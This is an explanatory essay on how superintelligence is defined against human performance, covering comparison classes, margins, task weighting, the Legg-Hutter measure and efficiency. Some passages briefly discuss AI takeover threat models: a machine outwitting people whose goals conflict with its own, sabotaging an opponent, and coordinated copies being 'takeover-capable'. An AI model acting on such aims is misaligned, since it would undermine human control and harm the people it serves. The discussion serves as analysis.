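# Defining superintelligence by comparison with human performance

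## The definition and its parts

A superintelligence is commonly defined as a system that outperforms all humans on human-relevant tasks, meaning problems that people face or want solved. The system would most likely be an artificial intelligence (AI), but the definition could also fit a biological brain or a network of many machines. Philosophers and computer scientists have used the idea since the 1960s to discuss what might happen if machines became better than people at thinking. For most of that time, hardly anyone had a practical reason to define it precisely.

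At the end of September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the new term has the old statutory meaning of AI, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have set. An email spam filter meets that definition. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Representative Ted Lieu of California predicted in December that Congress would reserve the term for large language models close to or above "the high bar of super intelligence".

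Where that bar is set could decide whether someone goes to prison. Earlier in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, with sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the banned system as one that exceeds human cognitive ability. The sponsors' own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, uses the phrase "match or exceed". Only the sponsors' wording covers a system that is exactly as good as people.

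Forecasts have the same weakness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in the late 1990s that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. Anyone scoring that prediction in 2033 must first decide what counts as superhuman AI.

A hypothetical system might be better than every human at mathematics and unable to cook, but able to design a robot that cooks. Reasonable people can agree on every fact about this system and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent, because the definition leaves details open and they fill them in differently.

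### From Good to Bostrom

The idea is older than the present use of the word "superintelligence". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He inferred that such a machine would design better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". His definition compares the machine with the cleverest individual person. It covers every intellectual activity and requires a wide lead, but doesn't specify how wide. The mathematics system might meet this definition without being able to cook, since cooking may not be an intellectual activity, but it would still have to outdo the best novelist and the best trial lawyer.

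Three decades later, Bostrom (1998) replaced Good's term with "superintelligence". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". "Practically" allows a few exceptions, while Good's definition allowed none. But the fields include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a machine that excelled only at proofs would not qualify. Bostrom left open whether the intellect is conscious and what it is made of, mentioning networked computers and cultured brain tissue as possibilities. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but he did not regard them as intellects, and in many fields they perform far worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

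Most later writers quote the definition in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he tentatively counts an intellect as a superintelligence if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel trace the concept from Good to this definition, which they regard as its formal version, though they also criticize it in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). Bostrom again left open how a superintelligence would be built and whether it would be conscious, in a passage that *AI as IA* (2025), a study of using AI to augment human thinking, quotes at length.

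The definition changed in two ways between 1998 and 2014. The "best human brains" became "humans", which could mean the best individual, a typical one, or everybody working together. "Field" became "domains of interest", which left open whose interest counted. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a group at Google DeepMind, addresses both ambiguities. It requires superhuman ability across virtually all domains "of human interest and activity", and it raises the human standard to large groups of experts. These writers would all say they mean roughly the same thing by superintelligence, but a machine could meet one of their definitions and fail another.

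### Tasks, performance and narrow skill

In these comparisons, a task is a situation with a goal, some means of acting, and a way to score the result. Proving a given theorem and serving dinner for four by eight o'clock are both tasks. Performance is the score that a person or system gets under stated conditions. A proof is easy to score because a checker can verify it line by line. Scoring the dinner requires tasters, who may disagree. Bostrom's 1998 definition includes "general wisdom", which has no agreed test, so that part of the definition rests on judgement.

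The word "cognitive" in the 2014 sentence further complicates the cooking example. Read strictly, it covers choosing the menu and timing the dishes but not the physical work, so a system that wrote flawless recipes but could not lift a pan would then qualify. The broader phrase "human-relevant tasks" includes the physical work too, because people want the meal itself. Below, "superintelligence" has this broader sense and covers only what a system can do directly with its current abilities, unless the indirect version is named.

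Without a qualifier, "superintelligence" implies being better than people at a broad range of tasks, not just one. Chess programs have beaten the best players since the 1990s, but writers call them narrow AI because their skill does not carry over to other tasks. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark, the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall, and a self-driving car could not submit a valid chess move even with a chessboard in full view of its cameras. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, for the same reason. Usage is not quite uniform, since Bostrom also speaks of "domain-specific" superintelligences.

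Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks, so it has the breadth of a superintelligence but not the level of ability. The mathematics system doesn't fit on the single scale that writers often use, which runs from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence, because it is far above AGI in one subject and below any competent teenager in another. It is also broader than a chess program, since designing a working robot takes a good deal of mechanics, electronics and some idea of what people like to eat. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this uneven profile "strange intelligence" and expect AI systems generally to have it. If they are right, most real systems will look more like the mathematics system than like a uniformly brilliant mind, and whether they count as superintelligent will depend on the details of the definition.

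### Ability and motivation

Doing well at a task takes both knowing how to do it and applying that knowledge. A gifted student who hands in a blank exam paper has not become less intelligent. When people talk about intelligence, they mostly mean the first part, ability, but a test score reflects both ability and motivation.

Suppose the mathematics system could design the cooking robot but never does so unprompted, or refuses when someone asks. Its ability is the same in either case, and a definition based on ability gives the same verdict. Some definitions do not keep the two apart. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a superintelligence as surpassing people in virtually all domains and adds that it "can potentially set its own goals". On that wording, a machine that outdid everyone at everything while working only on problems that people handed to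 it would seem to fall short. (The "can potentially" softens this, and one could read the clause as naming one more ability.)

A good reason to leave motivation out of the definition is that what a system could do and what it would do are separate questions in assessing risk. A definition that includes independent goals assumes an answer to the second question before anyone has examined the system. The second half of the ban that Sanders and Casar propose keeps the questions separate by covering systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute" the disempowerment of humanity. A system with that capability would be illegal even if it had no inclination to use it.

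The distinction also affects how to read evidence. A correct proof shows that the mathematics system had the ability to produce it, but if the system produces nothing, an examiner cannot tell from the score alone whether it lacked the ability or had no reason to try.

### Five choices

Anyone who applies the definition to a real system has to make five choices, and most published definitions spell out only some of them.

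The comparison class is the set of humans that the system must beat, such as the best individual, a group of experts, or all of humanity. A larger class makes the test harder. The system in the example beats every living mathematician individually, but it might not beat all of them working together for a decade. Under a definition that requires this, the system could fail even in mathematics, the one field where it clearly wins. In cooking, replacing the best chef with the median person would not change the result, because the system makes a worse omelette than either.

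The definitions also require a margin over human performance. Good wrote "far" and Bostrom wrote "much" and later "greatly", but neither gave a number. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a proposal for grading AI systems by level, sets a numerical test. For each family of tasks, it divides the system's average lead over a panel of experts by the standard error of that lead, which measures how far chance could have moved it. The result must reach a threshold, for example 2. A very small lead can pass if there are enough tasks, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number. Over 10,000 mathematics problems, a lead of one fiftieth of a standard deviation would be enough. The test is useful for establishing that the lead is real, but "greatly exceeds" suggests a large lead.

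The problems and their weights are the choice on which the example turns most visibly. To combine many scores into one, somebody has to decide how much each problem counts. Theorists often call the rule that does this a prior, borrowing a term from probability. A prior usually states how likely each possibility is before any evidence comes in. Here it states how likely each problem is to turn up, as if an examiner drew problems from an urn, and the overall score is the average one would expect over many draws. (The best-known formal version, the Legg-Hutter measure, averages success over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight.)

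Suppose the mathematics system scores 1 in mathematics and 0 in cooking, while the best human mathematician scores 0.6 and the best human cook scores 0.9. If mathematics has weight w and cooking has weight 1 − w, the system's total is w and the human total is 0.6w + 0.9(1 − w). The system's total is higher when w is above roughly 0.69. Someone who thinks mathematics makes up three quarters of what matters will therefore rank the system higher, while someone who weights the two subjects equally will rank the humans higher, even though both have done the arithmetic correctly.

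An average also lets brilliance in one subject offset failure in another, which "virtually all domains" does not allow. That phrase suggests counting the domains in which the system wins, but the result depends on how the domains are divided. If there are 50 families of tasks and the system loses only at cooking, it wins 98 per cent of them. If cooking is then divided into ten families (baking, grilling, sauces and so on), its share drops to 83 per cent, though its abilities have not changed. The Kardashev-style proposal computes a share of this kind, with every family counting equally, and requires a win in all of them for its top level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more generally that, for any scoring model, someone could build another that is about equally plausible but gives a very different result.

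Other critics would drop the comparison with humans. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human intelligence is a bundle of specialised skills shaped by the pressures our species faced, and that there is no reason to expect the most capable machines to have the same skills. It proposes measuring how quickly and efficiently a system learns new skills on important tasks, including tasks that no human does. By that standard, the mathematics system's inability to cook matters less than how long it would take to learn. This is fair advice for people who build AI, but as a definition it leaves the same problem, since someone still has to decide how to weight "important" tasks, just as with tasks "of interest". Lawmakers and forecasters also have a reason to keep the human comparison, because they want to know when machines will outdo people at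 the things people do.

The fourth choice, the resource bound, limits the time, computing power, equipment and outside help that a system may use. It has to apply to the humans too, or the comparison means little. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* sets identical limits for the system and the experts, including caps on price. Genewein and colleagues allow their human experts ten years and the technology of 2010, and want the machine to finish in a tenth of the time or less. In the example, the bound might be an hour in an ordinary kitchen, and the system would then fail to produce dinner. It might instead be a year with a budget and a machine shop.

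The last choice is whether to count indirect achievement, which means doing a task well by first improving oneself, building a tool or making another system. Bostrom's 2014 book draws a similar distinction between an intellect's direct reach, what it can do at once, and its indirect reach, what it could come to do. Suppose a system cannot cook but, given a year and a machine shop, could build a robot that cooks well. If indirect achievement counts, the robot's cooking counts as the system's own. If only direct achievement counts, the system still cannot cook, and designing the robot is a separate achievement in engineering.

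These choices interact, so fixing one seldom settles whether a system is superintelligent. The mathematics system can serve a meal only if the definition counts indirect achievement, such as building a robot that cooks, and also allows enough time, such as a year in a machine shop rather than an hour in a kitchen. Even then, the system must beat the best chef by whatever margin the definition demands, and nobody has yet built the robot or tested its cooking. Someone who gives cooking almost no weight, however, could call the system superintelligent for its theorems alone.

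## Which humans must be surpassed, and by how much

The humans in the definition could be the median person, the best single person, the best person at each separate task, a large group of experts, or all of humanity. This list runs from the lowest standard to the highest, and the difference between them is large.

The median person is a very low bar for specialist work, since most people cannot read a chest X-ray or translate Finnish. In 2017, researchers compared CheXNet, a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, with four radiologists. It did better than three of them and worse than the fourth. Fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist, so CheXNet was probably better at this task than 99 per cent of people. Its rank among the experts, however, depended on which radiologists took part as well as on its own performance.

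Writers also disagree about where AGI belongs on this scale, which affects how much room is left above it. Genewein and colleagues put AGI at the level of the median person. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building either AGI or superintelligence, objects that "human-level" leaves open which humans and which abilities, and sets full AGI at or above "top human capability". That is far above Genewein and colleagues' threshold. They remark that a system that only matched human experts, but across a broad set of tasks, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

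### The best person and the best at each task

Matching experts at everything would be remarkable because no person does it. Suppose four people and a machine take tests in three subjects, each marked out of 100.

| | Mathematics | Cooking | Law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, a mathematician | 95 | 40 | 50 | 185 |
| Ben, a chef | 30 | 92 | 45 | 167 |
| Dan, a judge | 35 | 45 | 94 | 174 |
| Chloe, an all-rounder | 75 | 75 | 80 | 230 |
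| The machine | 85 | 85 | 85 | 255 |

Chloe has the highest total of the four people, and the machine beats her in every subject, so it outperforms the best single person. But Ada beats it at mathematics, Ben at cooking and Dan at law, so it loses to the best person in each subject.

Let H(p, t) be the score of person p at task t. The best single person's total is the maximum over p of the sum of H(p, t) over all tasks. The total for the best person at each task is the sum of the highest scores on each task, which here is 95 + 92 + 94 = 281. This sum is never lower than the best single person's total, and the two are equal only if one person is at least as good as everyone else at every task.

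Good's phrase "any man however clever" sets the higher bar, though its wording suggests a single rival. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) restates his definition in logical terms, requiring the machine to far surpass every human in every intellectual domain, including Ada in mathematics and Dan in law. Below, "outperforms all humans" has this sense, except where the rival is a group. Some definitions require the machine to surpass every human but don't require it in every domain. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked AI experts about machines that greatly surpass "every human in most professions", a standard a machine could meet even if Ben were a better cook.

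*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) points out that one person can learn only a small subset of what humans can do, and that people cannot simply copy skills from one person to another, whereas an AI could in principle combine all human skills. Such a system would on average outperform any individual, but perhaps not humanity acting as a single agent, because people working together can do things that none of them can do alone.

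In forecasting, the same term can refer to the performance of an individual or a group. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that "superforecaster" refers to people with exceptional talent for prediction, while recent studies measure "superforecaster level" by the pooled judgement of many experts. In one of these studies, each participant answered 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200, and the researchers combined the answers before comparing them with those of AI models. An AI at "superforecaster level" may therefore have matched one gifted forecaster or a crowd of them, which is usually much harder to beat.

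How much harder depends on the mistakes its members make. Suppose 100 forecasters are each typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, most of them cancel, and the average forecast is typically wrong by only 1 point. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because everyone reads the same newspapers, the average is still wrong by about 7 points, and recruiting another thousand forecasters would barely help. (The variance of the average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), where σ is the typical individual error, ρ the correlation and n the number of people.)

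In some kinds of work, adding people hardly helps. Bostrom doubts that any number of hired hacks could have written a novel as good as Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. If a committee writes worse novels than its best member, the group is easier to surpass than the individual, and the comparison classes are no longer in order of difficulty. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the "collective" as the best that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from the whole population could hypothetically achieve, either through its best individual or through a team of the ideal size. Under this definition, a group never does worse than its best member.

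### A research field with the tools of 2010

Genewein and colleagues then set the group's size at tens of thousands of experts working together on a single problem, roughly like an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts get ten years and the technology of 2010, and the machine must reliably outperform them in about a year or less. If the group has 50,000 members who each work 2,000 hours a year, it works a billion hours over the ten years.

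People can be surpassed only if their time is limited. A 1998 mailing-list post, *Re: Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI*, observes that if a superintelligence is computable, people with enough time and resources could in principle simulate it step by step, and so do everything it does. A billion hours of work is too little for this. At one step of arithmetic per second, the 50,000 experts would complete a total of 3.6 trillion steps by hand, and a modern AI chip can do that many in less than a hundredth of a second.

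The date is there because human performance improves with better tools, textbooks and schooling. A message quoted in the same 1998 post imagines giving Bostrom's definition to a philosopher in Roman times and asking for a test to give to members of the mailing list. Some members might have seemed superintelligent to the philosopher if they had a pocket calculator and a modern medical handbook. With the same brains but neither aid, they would probably have seemed rather slow in a test of Latin rhetoric.

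If the standard sets no date for the tools people may use, humans could, in the extreme case, match a superintelligence at anything by first building one. Genewein and colleagues chose limits that they think rule this out. A fixed date also keeps results stable, since a system that passes today cannot fail in five years just because people have better software. But it makes the standard less useful for judging whether people could compete with a machine or keep it under control, because in a real contest they would have whatever tools existed at the time, including other AI systems.

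Nobody can run this test as written, because today's experts have all used technology newer than 2010. An examiner could instead take problems that a whole field tried and failed to solve for a decade, and see whether a machine solves them in a year. This is only a rough substitute, because researchers in a real field compete for grants, duplicate each other's work and rarely all focus on one problem. The coordinated group in the definition should therefore do better than they did.

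Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, which they call "human obsolescence": a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. The team can always ignore the machine, so it should never do worse than the humans would by themselves. If adding the humans makes no difference, the machine must be at least as good as they are. The humans must also be unable to usefully correct it, and chess suggests that reaching this point can take much longer than matching human performance. For some years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, strong players working with chess programs could still beat programs working alone.

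They rejected the definition for two reasons. It could set the bar much higher than the contest with 50,000 experts does, especially if people can use AI to stay useful well into the superhuman range. The name is also misleading, because even a machine that needed no human help with its thinking would need people to direct it towards results they find worthwhile. The second objection is mostly to the name, so a different one would answer it. The first is a matter of taste about where to set the bar, although someone interested in the future of paid work might well prefer the higher one.

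### Everything except fine cuisine

A definition that requires a machine to far surpass humans in almost every domain must still settle which exceptions to allow. Joshua Fox's *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* describes a machine that far surpasses every human at everything except cooking fine cuisine. If superintelligence requires surpassing humans in all domains, this machine does not qualify, yet it could still find cures for cancer or conquer the earth. Fox concludes that surpassing people in all areas is sufficient to make a machine as consequential as a superintelligence, but not necessary.

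"Virtually all" seems the better wording because it allows this machine to qualify, but it doesn't specify how many exceptions are too many. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates Bostrom's definition with a diagram of 20 domains in which a superintelligence is ahead of humans in all but three. Few people would object if the three were cookery, carpentry and stand-up comedy, but most would hesitate to call the machine superintelligent if they were long-term planning, persuasion and scientific research. Whether a machine qualifies therefore depends on how much each domain counts, as well as on the number of exceptions.

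Fox would rather drop the list of domains. He thinks what matters most is whether an AI can outwit people when its goals conflict with theirs, which a machine might do without understanding cheesecake or why the comedian Benny Hill is funny. He excludes trivial cases, such as an airport monorail that carries a passenger to the wrong terminal against the passenger's wishes, or a virus that spreads despite every effort to stop it, because neither pursues complex goals in a complex environment. This is a sensible description of a dangerous machine, but as a definition of superintelligence it would mix ability with motivation, because Fox also requires that the machine be motivated to outwit people.

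### Ceilings

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky grades performance within a single domain. A subhuman system does worse than most people, and a par-human system does about as well as most, better in some places and worse in others. A weakly superhuman system beats everyone most of the time and most people all of the time. A strongly superhuman system beats everyone by a significant margin. Optimal performance leaves no room for improvement.

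In 1997 Deep Blue was at best weakly superhuman at chess, because it won its match against Kasparov but lost one of the six games. A grade still depends on which humans the system is compared with. CheXNet, for example, would be superhuman next to the general population but roughly par-human next to radiologists.

Yudkowsky includes the optimal grade because some tasks have a ceiling. In tic-tac-toe, two players who make no mistakes always draw, and a bright ten-year-old can learn to make none. No machine can beat that child, however powerful it is, so a definition that demanded a large lead in every domain would exclude every possible machine. Yudkowsky's superintelligence must instead be either strongly superhuman or optimal in each cognitive domain. (He adds that a superintelligence determined to win a real game might sabotage its opponent. That is a different task, with many more moves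 available.)

Many everyday tasks, such as spelling common words, giving the right change and finding the way home, are more like tic-tac-toe than chess, because a machine could at most match a competent adult. If such tasks make up a large share of what people do, a literal reading of "greatly exceeds" in "virtually all domains" may be impossible to satisfy. Yudkowsky's clause solves this problem when an examiner can tell that a performance is optimal. It helps less with a legal brief or a dinner, because nobody knows what the best possible one would be.

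When scores are close to the maximum, the size of a lead also depends on whether one compares correct answers or mistakes. Suppose the best human answers 98 per cent of questions correctly and a machine answers 99.8 per cent. The machine leads by only 1.8 percentage points, but it makes a tenth as many mistakes.

### Superiority without a list of tasks

Yudkowsky has also tried to define superiority without a list of tasks, by borrowing an idea from financial markets. Most investors cannot predict that a large company's shares will rise by 20 per cent over the next six months. The current price may well turn out to be wrong, but traders have already acted on the errors they could see, so an outsider has no good reason to think it is too low rather than too high.

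An agent has *epistemic efficiency* relative to a person if the person, on learning the agent's estimate of some quantity, should adopt it as their own best estimate, whatever else they know. The estimate need not be exact. A superintelligence might be unable to count the hydrogen atoms in the Sun exactly, but anyone who expected it to guess 10 per cent too low because hydrogen atoms are light should assume that it had already allowed for that. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to write, notes that such an agent must always be able to learn a model at least as accurate as any that a human or a human institution uses. The comparison can therefore be with an organisation as well as a person.

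*Instrumental efficiency* applies the same idea to actions. An agent has it if no human can expect to find a strategy that would serve the agent's goals better, given its options. Formally, if U measures how well the goals are met and the agent chooses policy π₀, no human can identify a policy π₁ with a visibly higher expected value of U. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares a chess program from 1985 with one from 2015. A good player can find habits that lose games, such as moving the queen too often, in the older program but not in the newer one. The best available explanation for any of the newer program's moves is that the move helps it to win.

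This approach works where performance has a ceiling. A perfect tic-tac-toe player is efficient because nobody can suggest a better move, even though a careful child can play just as well. According to Arbital, an agent efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain would almost certainly be a superintelligence. But if a chef can give Fox's machine even one useful tip on rescuing a sauce, the machine is not efficient relative to the chef.

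It is weaker on the size of the lead, because an agent can be efficient without having one. A program that only collected the world's best forecasts and combined them perfectly could be efficient relative to every forecaster without knowing anything they didn't. Because of the phrase "given the options open to the agent", a machine without arms might also count as instrumentally efficient if it made the best possible use of a text screen, even though it couldn't serve dinner. Finding one clearly better move is enough to show that a machine is not efficient, but failing to find one, however many times, cannot show that none exists. And since the strong conclusion requires efficiency in every domain, anyone who wants to check it still needs a list of tasks.

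### How large a lead

Chess has an unusually good scale for measuring leads. The best human player has a rating of about 2,840, a typical serious player about 1,500, and the best programs about 3,700. The last figure is rough, because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs. A player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game on average, with a draw counting as half a point. The best programs' lead of 860 points over the best human gives 0.993, so that human could expect less than one point from a hundred games. Few people would deny that the programs' play "greatly exceeds" human performance.

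The same lead looks smaller when compared with the spread among humans. The best human is about 1,340 points ahead of the typical serious player, considerably more than the best programs are ahead of the best human. If a machine had to surpass the champion by as much as the champion surpasses the typical serious player, today's chess programs would not count as greatly superhuman. Both yardsticks are reasonable, and "greatly" could refer to either.

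*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* avoids the word by dividing the system's lead by its standard error. In symbols, the margin in each family of tasks is

m = (q_A − q_H) / (s/√n),

where q_A and q_H are the average scores of the system and the experts, n is the number of tasks, and s is the standard deviation of the differences between them from task to task. Anyone with the scores can calculate m and get the same answer, which is a real improvement on adverbs. The threshold that m must reach also has to be public before the test begins, so nobody can adjust it after seeing the results.

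The threshold is still arbitrary. The proposal's example of 2 corresponds to a conventional 95 per cent confidence level. The number of tasks matters at least as much as the threshold. The proposal allows a family to contain as few as five tasks, in which case the system needs a lead of about 0.9 standard deviations, compared with about 0.02 over 10,000 tasks.

Small tests can also fail a system whose true lead is large enough to pass. Suppose there are 50 families, and the system's true lead gives an average m of 3 in each. In any one family, the measured m will fall below 2 by chance about 16 per cent of the time. If the families vary independently, the system will clear all 50 in fewer than one attempt in 5,000. Giving every family four times as many tasks would raise the average m to 6, and the same system would then pass almost every time.

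Someone must also choose the opponents. Under the proposal, these would be a vetted set of expert groups, but the best automated systems could be used instead. A machine that beat those systems would outperform other machines, but whether it also outperformed people would depend on how good the systems were.

### Cost, speed and reliability

A single score also leaves out the resources used to achieve it. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 per cent on a set of visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark. Online workers averaged about 64 per cent on puzzles from the same benchmark. But the model outperformed the typical person with no limit on spending. It attempted each puzzle 1,024 times at a cost of roughly $3,000, while a person would solve one for about $5. A limit of $10 a puzzle would have covered only about three attempts.

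A judgment that AI falls short of humans because it costs more is unlikely to hold for long. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a 600-fold cost disadvantage would disappear in under five years, even if the model never got better at puzzles. They also cite data showing that the price of reaching a given score on reasoning, mathematics and science tests fell 13-fold a year, which would close the gap in two and a half years.

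Whether a machine outperforms humans can depend on its speed. Bostrom describes a "speed superintelligence", a mind that can do everything a human mind can, only much faster. On an exam without a time limit, it might get the same mark as a good student. If both had one hour to do a year's worth of reading, it would win easily. But a program that diagnosed heart attacks better than any cardiologist would be useless in an ambulance if it took two days. The DeepMind group's benchmark makes speed part of the definition, so a machine that found a better answer than the 50,000 experts but needed nine years would not qualify.

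Reliability matters most when failures do serious harm. An autopilot that landed more smoothly than the best human pilot on 999 flights out of 1,000 and crashed on the other would win on a count of better landings, but it would be too dangerous to use. Go programs that normally beat professionals easily have repeatedly lost to strange tactics that would not fool a human amateur. Yudkowsky's "weakly superhuman" grade allows occasional defeats. So does a definition based on average performance, as long as the system does well enough the rest of the time, but one based on worst-case performance may not.

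### Smarter than anyone, or smarter than everyone

The highest standard of comparison is all of humanity, and it has several names. Bostrom's 2014 book calls the combined intellectual capability of all humans the "civilization baseline" and uses "strong superintelligence" for a level vastly above it. He fixes the baseline at the time of writing, and Genewein and colleagues later fixed theirs at 2010. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, he envisages a machine reaching human level, then a "crossover" after which its own work mainly drives its improvement, then the civilization baseline, and finally strong superintelligence.

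This order could be reversed if human capabilities keep growing while the threshold for strong superintelligence stays fixed at its 2014 level. People may then keep doing most of the work of improving the machine for longer than Bostrom's curve suggests, and the machine could pass that threshold before it reached the crossover.

Writers also use the terms differently. On the AI Alignment Forum, a research website, an entry edited by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala uses "strong superintelligence" for a superintelligence whose design differs from that of the human brain. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reserves "superintelligence" for systems far beyond the best human brains and calls a system "ultraintelligent" if it surpasses all human intelligence and can improve its own architecture. Good originally used "ultraintelligent" for a machine that surpasses any individual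 human.

People who work on AI risk have argued online about whether to add another term, "overwhelming superintelligence". The participant who proposed it wanted a name for an AI so far beyond humanity that people would have to change by a comparable amount to keep up. On this view, "superintelligence" is already starting to mean systems that are brilliant at some coding tasks and unimpressive elsewhere, and defending the old meaning is a waste of effort. The new phrase is awkward enough that marketing departments are unlikely to adopt it. Researchers also need a word for moderately superhuman systems, because they expect to study and use many of them before an overwhelming one exists.

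Some of the others saw no reason to give up the original word so quickly. They pointed out that Bostrom's definition already requires great superiority across nearly all domains, and that a pocket calculator might qualify under the looser usage. The word's history partly supports them. Good and Bostrom, in his 1998 definition, both compared the machine with individuals, so "smarter than any human" is the older meaning, and "smarter than humanity" needs a qualifier.

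Another objection was that "overwhelming" describes the outcome of a contest, which depends on the defenders as well as the machine. An AI could overwhelm a badly prepared world without being smarter than humanity, just as people have seized power over countries while being only slightly shrewder than their rivals, and only in some respects. One participant suggested calling such systems "takeover-capable". That term is clearer if the concern is who ends up in control, because it implies nothing about intelligence.

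The debate also showed that it is hard to decide how many AI systems and how many people to compare. An AI developer may run many copies of a system, none of them threatening alone. If the copies can coordinate, it makes sense to compare the whole group with the people who might oppose it. Counting all eight billion humans would overstate the strength of that opposition, because people could use only as much of their combined intelligence as they could organise in time.

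## How the problems are weighted

A system that beats the best humans at every task is better overall, however much each task counts. If it leads by dᵢ on task i, and the weights wᵢ are never negative and add up to 1, its overall lead is the sum of wᵢdᵢ, which is positive when every dᵢ is. But if the system loses at even one task, whether it is better overall depends on the weighting, because giving that task nearly all the weight can put the system behind.

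Suppose the tasks fall into three families: mathematics, programming and nursing. A system scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, while the best humans score 0.7 in each.

| Weights for mathematics, programming, nursing | System | Best humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| one third each | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

In the top row, the system's total is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. More generally, if nursing has weight v and the other two families share the rest, the total is 0.9 − 0.7v. The system is ahead when v is below 2/7, or about 0.29.

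Equal weights put the system slightly behind, but as with cooking earlier, the result depends on how the examiner divides the problems into families. Equal weights are therefore less neutral than they may look. If the examiner counted writing new code and repairing old code as separate families, and the system scored 0.9 at both, its total would rise to 0.725.

### Weighting by simplicity

Weighting tasks by some property of the tasks themselves avoids the question of which tasks matter. The Legg-Hutter measure weights them by their simplicity. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from an informal idea of intelligence as the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It then describes every task as an exchange of signals between an agent, which can be anything that chooses actions, and its environment. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends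 back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1.

In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Its action is 0, 1 or 2, the observation is how the coins fell, and the agent gets a reward if its guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess 1, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

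The measure adds up an agent's results in all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its score. E contains every environment that a computer program can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight of the environment is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves it. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

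Legg and Hutter could not weight the environments in E equally, because E is infinite. Any positive weight, repeated infinitely often, adds up to infinity, and a weight of zero would give every agent a score of zero. They give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the first four numbers just as well and gives 58 for the fifth, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

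The formula weights an environment by how simple it is to describe, not by how easy it is for an agent to do well there. A very complicated environment gets a tiny weight because its description is long, even if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined a few years earlier, has the highest possible score. At each step, it considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, treat AIXI as the top end of a continuum, with AGI and superintelligence further down. They use the score to illustrate the limit of judging systems on broader and broader sets of tasks, not as a literal measure.

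The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because chess is only one of infinitely many environments and has a small weight. Legg and Hutter argue that a very crude learner would score higher. Their example keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards after which observations, takes the most promising action 90 per cent of the time and acts at random otherwise. This ranking seems fair if the aim is to measure generality, but the implications for people are more awkward. Because much of the human brain handles information from human senses, Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. If they would not, a program that nobody would call superintelligent could outscore every human.

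### Shortest programs and reference machines

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can calculate K for every description. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all possible descriptions in order and print the first whose K exceeds a million bits. If that short program were a few thousand bits long in total, the shortest way to produce the description would take at most a few thousand bits, which contradicts its K being more than a million.

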